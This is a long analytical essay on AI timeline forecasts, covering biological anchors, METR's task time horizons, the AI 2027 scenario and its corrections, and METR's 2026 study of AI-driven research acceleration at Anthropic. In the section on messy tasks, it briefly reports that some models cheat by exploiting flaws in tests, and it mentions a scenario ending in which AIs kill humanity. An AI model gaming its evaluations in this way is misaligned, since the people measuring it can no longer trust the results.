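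Suppose the brain performs ten times as many operations as Cotra thought. The AI model then needs ten times as much computing per second. It is also larger, so it needs more training examples. Cotra estimates that the computing needed for training rises about a hundredfold. That is 6.6 doublings, which take about five years at 1.3 doublings a year.

An error in the estimated speed of algorithmic progress has a much larger effect. The table shows how changing one input moves the date in the example. It leaves out the limits on each trend.

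| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2043 |
| Brain performs ten times more operations | 2048 |
| Brain performs ten times fewer operations | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve three times as fast from 2020 | 2033 |
| Algorithms improve ten times as fast from 2020 | 2025 |

The neuroscience matters less to the forecast than the economic and technical trends. An error about the brain changes the gap between available and required computing power only once, while an error in a growth rate adds up every year. Cotra spent most of her time on the computing requirement and the least on algorithms.

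Hadshar replaced the model's growth rates with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years and budgets to double every 8.4 years. With Cotra's anchors unchanged, these rates moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. Slower budget growth caused more of the delay than any other input. But the superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and companies had already spent more than that by 2023, so the later date deserves little weight.

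### Cotra's revision and AI's own contribution

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040, partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast and she had become more optimistic about training with short horizons. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, which accounts for part of the ten-year shift.

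Cotra also corrected the hardware numbers. Newer chips were better than the ones she had used, large companies paid less for them, and developers had learned to use more of their capacity. She now estimated a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025, almost ten times the amount in the example. This moves the example's date only about two and a half years earlier.

The 2020 model left out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research before it becomes transformative. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this feedback in 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He starts from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and guesses that AI able to do all of them needs 10,000 times more effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms). Between those two points, AI takes over a growing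 share of tasks, including research, and this speeds up further progress.

Davidson's full report, on Coefficient Giving's website, gives a median of three years to go from 20% to 100%. If effective compute grew at a steady 3.6-fold a year, the same increase would take about seven years, so the three-year figure depends heavily on growth accelerating. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), reports that Davidson's changes moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

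Davidson's model includes the feedback loop that forecasters disagree about most, but in 2023 he had to guess how strong it would be. Cotra returned to the subject in November 2026 with a calculation about Anthropic.

### Assumed and actual growth

Alexander uses a comparison by John Crox, who in 2025 checked the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson against data and projections from the research group Epoch AI. The table shows how many times larger each quantity becomes each year. The assumed growth in training computation follows from the other two assumed numbers.

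| Quantity | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Training computation | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computing fairly accurately, even though companies have since spent heavily on data centres. Their estimate of training computation was too low because they left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in doublings.

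Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that classify images. By 2019, the best program needed 44 times less computing to match one from 2012, which means the computing needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test. Later research found that the speed of progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is higher on difficult ones. Even assuming the original 16 months would have underestimated progress, since it implies an improvement of only 1.7 times a year.

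Cotra had said that this was her least researched input. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised her for using single values instead of ranges for this input and for the fall in prices. Ranges would have given early dates a higher probability than the 8% she gave to 2030. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test models of this kind by varying the assumptions and comparing the results with outcomes.

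With the newer numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* attributes the change partly to faster growth and partly to AI already being able to automate something like 1% to 10% of the tasks in AI research, which suggests that full automation needs less computing power than Davidson had assumed. This second correction comes from observing AI systems, so the estimate now depends less on biology.

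The anchors also lead to a date near 2030 if algorithms keep improving as fast as they have. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* finds that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will likely be feasible by the end of the decade. If algorithms become three times more efficient every year from 2020 to 2030, such a run will be equivalent to about 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, and about a third of the medium-horizon median. At Cotra's assumed rate of 1.3, the same run would be equivalent to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP and exceed only the lifetime anchor's median.

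Alexander concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, but he is comparing that date with other people's current forecasts, not with the arrival of AGI. The LEAP panel's median in 2026 was still 2050. The errors in the growth rates are a better reason to expect an earlier date, but they don't show that the anchors are correct.

### Do biological quantities constrain AI?

Yudkowsky thinks the anchors are the wrong starting point for a forecast. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He argues that they use computation just as differently. Neurons work in parallel and fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip can perform a billion sequential steps in that second. A skilled designer could therefore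 build a mind that needs fewer operations than the brain.

Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how fast knowledge about AI grows, and how much computing AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first. Yudkowsky compares forecasting from that graph to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

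His objection is strongest against the lifetime and evolution anchors, which estimate the total computation in a biological process and assume that training an AI will require a similar amount. It is weaker against the three horizon anchors, which base the model's size on the brain but estimate the number of training examples from experience with real neural networks.

Defenders of the model reply that a rough range is better than none. Alexander treats such forecasts as small pieces of evidence that reduce near-total uncertainty to partial uncertainty. Cotra also gives a reason to think evolution's total computation is more than enough. She estimates that training AlphaStar took less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons.

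Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently wide range can contain the right date by coincidence. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude in computing power, but exponential growth turns that into a much smaller range of dates. The two anchors are 33 years apart at the example's 1.3 doublings a year, and only 13 years apart at the actual growth rate since 2020. The dates are close enough to be useful only if growth continues for long enough. With Cotra's limits on prices and algorithms, the evolution anchor doesn't reach a 50% chance until about 2090, as *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* points out, while all the others do by 2060.

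Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050 partly because researchers would look for a better approach if the existing one would take that long. According to Alexander, no new approach had made Cotra's framework obsolete by early 2026, and existing methods had improved faster than she assumed. Researchers can now estimate how quickly algorithms improve, which Moravec could not. They still don't know how much computing AGI requires at a given level of knowledge, so the forecast date depends on which anchor a forecaster finds most convincing.

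## AI 2027 and the extrapolation of task length

Forecasters who don't know how much computing AGI needs can extrapolate from what AI systems can already do. Many of them use the task time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The AI Futures Project based the timeline for *AI 2027* on it and, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

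### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR explains its method on a regularly updated web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, so a computer can check the result.
2. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
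3. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls from near 100% success on short tasks towards zero on long ones. The length at which it crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, which has a constant doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. Its odds of success are about even across tasks of that length, but they vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

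In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with 50% reliability. It had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 to around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR expected AI to do many week-long tasks within two to four years if the trend continued.

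*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish now doubles every 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes 5.6 doublings, which happened in about 20 months rather than the 39 it would have taken at the old rate of one doubling every seven months or so.

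How fast task length appears to grow depends partly on which tasks METR uses. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested many of the same models. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the period since 2024. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed.

### Success rates, long tasks and judgement

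GPT-5's horizon was 26 minutes at an 80% success rate, about a fifth of its 50% horizon. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals about ten months of progress. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one accurately. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so choosing one over the other mostly shifts a forecast date by a fixed amount.

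Long tasks are scarce, partly because timing people on them is slow and expensive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review, reports that participants in the original study had at most eight hours. By January 2026 METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had human times for only five and estimated the rest. A month later it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12 hours literally, although she now works at METR. She gives more weight to the model's having solved 14 of 19 very long software tasks at least some of the time. In May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

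Errors in the human times may matter less for forecasting than they seem to. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with those times treated as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at four months per doubling that shifts a forecast date by only about five months. As with the biological anchors, an error in the level affects a forecast much less than an error in the growth rate. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

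The tasks are also cleaner than most real work. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire with no background knowledge of the project could do in two hours. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and worse again when METR scored their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Some models also cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests, and METR (2026) found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted those runs.

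METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. In its new report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a problem for forecasts of automated AI research based on coding time horizons, because researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running as well as write the code.

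### The scenario and its year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable. Later that year OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world. In March 2027 it has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. AI then speeds up AI research, and OpenBrain reaches superintelligence within the year. The story has two alternative endings, a "race" in which the AIs eventually kill humanity and a more hopeful "slowdown".

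AI 2027 is a scenario written one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It compares itself to a war game about Taiwan, which can be useful even though nobody expects the war to go exactly that way. But it also states that its goal is predictive accuracy, so it is fair to check its dates against what happens.

Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026) that the *AI 2027* timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. One of the authors explains in the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that when this median moved to 2028, it was too late to rewrite everything. Lifland's median was 2030. A footnote on the front page stated that the scenario showed "something like our mode", and *AI 2027* added a more visible note in November 2025. The difference between the scenario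 and the medians was disclosed from the beginning, but a reader who sees 2027 in the title can easily miss a footnote.

### From a fifteen-minute horizon to a date

The scenario came with a timeline model, which forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. Its simpler version, called time horizon extension, started in April 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need and calculated how long repeated doubling would take to reach it. Lifland chose ten years of human work, while Nikola Jurkovic, who made the forecast with him, chose a month and a half.

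Their median for the first doubling was 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave most of the remaining weight to a constant doubling time, and 10% to growth that slows down. The table compares the two main curves at these median settings, counting about 167 working hours to a month.

| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
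|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | January 2029 | September 2027 |
| 10 years of work | May 2031 | May 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | January 2029 |

The faster curve is the geometric series described earlier for layers of infrastructure. Its doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. On this curve, which carried nearly half the forecast's weight at the median settings, every threshold is reached before January 2029, however demanding it is. Raising the requirement from six weeks of work to ten years adds only eight months, compared with 28 months on the curve with a constant doubling time.

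The assumption that each doubling is 10% faster than the last affects the forecast far more than the threshold does. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite in October 2032, and at 15%, in October 2027.

The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research as it improved, from 1.1 times the normal speed at the start to about 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. Even the "exponential" case therefore grew faster than exponentially in calendar time. The forecasters then added some time for making the system cheap and fast enough.

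A second version, called benchmarks and gaps, started from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It estimated when AI would match the best humans on those tasks, then added time for the differences between them and real work, such as larger and more complex software projects. The forecasters ran both versions many times with different settings to represent uncertainty. With Lifland's settings, the median was August 2027 for the first version and December 2028 for the second.

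### titotal's critique and Lifland's answers

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied point by point in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. Someone could start it at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes and it would still reach infinity on the same day. Lifland answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. The speed of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a much weaker AI would be further back on the same curve. This is a reasonable defence of the curve's behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the curve should have this shape.

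Lifland gives two arguments for acceleration. First, an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if anyone ever builds one, the doublings must speed up at some point. Second, very long tasks all draw on similar skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one should be easier than going from one minute to two. He now thinks he should have given acceleration a probability above 45%.

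Cotra also suggests that an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to manage software projects of any size, because a month-long project usually breaks down into shorter pieces. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it.

These arguments make eventual acceleration plausible, but they give little indication of when it would start or how strong it would be. METR compared several curves in 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. Lifland agrees that the data are weak evidence either way. He used his own coding experience to estimate the difficulty of various doublings, without looking at what his answers implied. By those estimates, each doubling gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years.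 The forecast date therefore depends most on a number that comes largely from intuition.

Data since March 2025 has not shown whether the horizon's doubling time is constant or shrinking. The horizon has doubled about 5.6 times in the 20 months since then, which fits a constant doubling time of 3.6 months. It fits equally well with a doubling time that started at 4.5 months, shrank by 10% with each doubling, and would now be 2.5 months. The next ten doublings would take 36 months on the constant curve and 16 on the accelerating one. METR also changed its tasks during this period, which makes it even harder to tell the curves apart.

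The choice of scale is a problem here too, as it was with the evidence from chess ratings. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which model is better but not how many times better. If so, a faster doubling of the horizon need not mean that ability is growing faster.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that a few years earlier AI had been slowing research down, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. This was a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5 and sped up research 3.06 times. Lifland had meant to average only the gains above normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a speed of 1.87. Fixing this moved the median nine months later.

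The write-up of the benchmarks-and-gaps version showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used the forecasters' own dates for when AI would master the benchmark. Lifland defends adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, but he clarified the text. He also conceded that the RE-Bench part had little point, and the group dropped it from its next model.

Another complaint was that the authors had widely shared a graph whose rising curve through METR's data did not come from their model. Lifland apologised and later found a further error in the curve, which made the horizon grow too quickly in 2025. He points out that the model's real curve was lower, so new results would have looked better for *AI 2027* against it. This is true, but readers who saw new models land near the published curve were still comparing them with the wrong forecast.

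Finally, titotal drew six curves that arguably all fit the past data but put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part and said it would have fit on their own blog, but they disagree with titotal about what to do next. titotal advises people not to base life decisions on such models and to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that someone deciding whether to go to law school already relies on some guess about AGI, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* takes a similar position while accepting many of the technical faults.

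The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The two critics' corrections, along with a few of the group's own fixes, moved the median of the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The correction moved the median back 27 months without any new information about AI. A deadline based on the original median would have been badly wrong according to the corrected model. The correction matters much less for deciding whether to prepare at all, because a 30% chance of something this disruptive is still a good reason to prepare.

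### Grading the predictions for 2025

*AI 2027* contains many dated, checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) converted each quantitative prediction into a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. They grouped the predictions by category and combined the categories in several ways. The results ranged from 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, which they summarised as roughly 65%.

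Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse indicator than grouping predictions by subject. Grouping stops a subject with many predictions from dominating the result, but someone has to choose the categories, and Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work. They preferred the less flattering number, which makes deliberate bias less likely.

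Individual measures varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario had a company worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph.

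AI's contribution to research was behind the schedule in AI 2027, mainly because the estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025 had since been revised down. This measure matters most for the later part of the scenario, because the events of 2027 depend on AI greatly accelerating research, while those of 2025 mostly continue existing trends. A good grade for 2025 therefore only weakly supports the 2027 forecast.

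Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the pace to estimate new dates. In the scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence at the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these steps would take 32 and 51 months, moving the period to late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

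By July 2026, they had raised the preliminary figure to about 75% based on more data, and in August they put it at 70–90%. If progress continued at those rates, the superhuman coder that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028.

### Later, then earlier

The group's newer forecasts use a slightly different milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The table gives the medians for coding automation, so its first row isn't exactly comparable with the others.

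| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Several things pushed the forecast dates later during 2025, including corrections to the old model and progress that was less dramatic than some people had thought possible. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 fell far short of that. He still thought progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate. By December the AI Futures Project had lengthened its estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to around 5.5 or 6. Its new model, which was about to be released, also properly accounted for diminishing returns to software research.

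GPT-5 shows how little evidence there was for the change in doubling time. Its 80% horizon was 26 minutes, up from 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a doubling time of about seven months (the old trend) if measured from Claude's release in February, or about four months (the faster trend) if measured from the start of the forecast in April.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median back from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give several reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had switched to METR's enlarged task set, which showed a faster trend, and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from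 three years to one.

In August the group changed its method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added forecasts based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest uplift forecast uses Kokotajlo's three estimates:

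- Uplift is now 2, so engineers work twice as fast with AI.
- The gain above normal speed, now 1, doubles every five months.
- An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, a gain of 19.

Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. But the present uplift is very uncertain. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees in a survey estimated 4 on average, which is probably too high. With the other two numbers unchanged, the automated coder arrives in May 2029 if the uplift is 1.2 and in September 2027 if it is 4.

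The three methods produced similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the settings for each method. The group also said it assumed development would go as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates exclude delays caused by regulation. It revised the dates again in November 2026.

### What the revisions show

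Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved both earlier and later, and the revisions were small compared with the stated uncertainty. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A good forecaster should revise dates often when evidence arrives quickly, and the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable. A date that only moved later would suggest that the forecaster was protecting a favourite theory.

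But only some of the changes in the forecast dates were responses to AI progress. The largest correction to the original forecasting model was to its code. METR's enlarged task set made recent progress look faster, although the AI models tested were largely the same. Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon from three years to one based on his impression of one AI model, which brings the forecast forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. So the dates respond to evidence, but they are also unstable because they depend on choices that nobody can yet check.

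Forecasters who revise quickly can also overshoot. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 was released, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. Faisal's figure of about a working week in November is close to the top of her original range and well below her revised guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

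A government that had tied a deadline to Kokotajlo's median would have had to move it three times in 16 months. A looser version of his forecast, that automated coding had at least roughly even odds of arriving by the end of 2029, would not have needed revision. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and look at the same data, but Lifland's median has stayed about two years later than Kokotajlo's as new evidence has moved both.

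## The November 2026 estimate of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts depended partly on how much AI was already speeding up the people who build it. Estimates ranged from 1.04x to 4x. On 5 November, METR published a direct study of this at Anthropic. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its dates for automated AI research to 2027.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

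METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, by a small team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

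Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR, which did not try the unreleased models itself, worked from their benchmark scores and the date each became available to most Anthropic employees. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it.

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The earlier rate was therefore about 15 points a year.

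The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. As with von Foerster's margin of error, this interval mostly reflects scatter around the chosen trend lines. Other reasonable choices give different estimates, and METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, below the interval. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

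Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI warned in its own study of earlier accelerations that tasks whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

METR also guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

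### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

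An outsider therefore has to decide how far to trust METR. Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions, and METR disclosed facts that reflect badly on the process. For example, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, and one member of METR's team had declined a job offer that Anthropic made before or during the work. METR also acknowledges that it depends on companies' goodwill for future access.

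Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a commercial reason to make its progress look fast. But its public statements had been more modest than METR's finding. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

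The redacted material might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

### Could something else explain the new pace?

Anthropic's acceleration has a precedent in the AI industry. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step.

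The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, responded to METR's assessment by looking at each company separately. On this reading, the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show a similar break only in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up about twofold once, and Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. Coding agents were not good enough in 2024 for AI assistance to explain the break that year, so nostalgebraist sees no need to invoke it for the 2025 break either.

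This fits the lower figure for all developers and METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's guess about the present pace, and the evidence for that guess is not public. Future data could help distinguish between the two explanations. If a better training method raised Anthropic's pace once, the company's scores should continue along roughly the present line. If AI is the main cause and keeps improving, the line should get steeper, and other companies with comparable AI should speed up a second time.

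The shape of the recent trend is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that the data also fit quite well with a sudden jump followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one. The jump comes with Mythos Preview, the first of a class of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus series. dprkay guesses that the pace is now about double but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. Hiring may also have contributed to the speedup. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mention it, one as the biggest factor. The error bars are large enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

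Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone would support a single jump with no change in pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop that Good described.) He argues that the unreleased models rule out that explanation. But dprkay's fit, which includes those models, still requires a jump as well as a steeper slope. This weakens the case for a full doubling more than the case for some acceleration.

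### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, because their work is only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her calculation has four steps:

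1. **AI has roughly doubled overall progress.** She measures progress by the growth of effective compute.
2. **Better algorithms must supply the whole increase.** The growth rates of training computation and algorithms add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. Doubling the total from two to four, with training computation still contributing one, requires three units from algorithms. They must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the growth, the factor is 2.5. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, then widens this to 2 to 3 because she is unsure of the acceleration and of AI's share in it.
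3. **Labour and computing for experiments matter equally.** In the simplest economic model of this kind, called Cobb–Douglas, the speed of discovery is the square root of labour times experimental computing. If the computing stays on its old path, discovering things three times as fast takes nine times the labour. The range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.
4. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. After several months at the higher pace, AI has to supply more than it did at the start. Cotra's final figure is about ten.

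She compares a tenfold increase to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because a large team wastes effort on coordination.

The result depends heavily on the first number. The table repeats steps 2 and 3 for different accelerations, assuming that AI causes all of the acceleration and that algorithms previously supplied half of the growth.

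| Overall pace | Required pace of algorithmic progress | Required labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's range of uncertainty thus runs from AI that is a useful tool to AI that transforms the whole job. The third step also affects the estimate. Tripling the pace would take about five times the labour if labour counted for two thirds of discovery instead of half, and 27 times the labour if it counted for only a third.

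Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to the figure of about twelve in informal reports from Anthropic's staff. This is weak support, because METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people answer such questions inaccurately.

Other recent estimates were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6. Kokotajlo's August estimates for software engineers imply a factor of about 2.5 by November. Both figures cover only engineering, but AI helps most with that part of research. It is hard to see how AI could speed up all research labour tenfold while speeding up engineering by a factor of only 2.5. Either these earlier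 estimates were far too low or one of the four steps is wrong.

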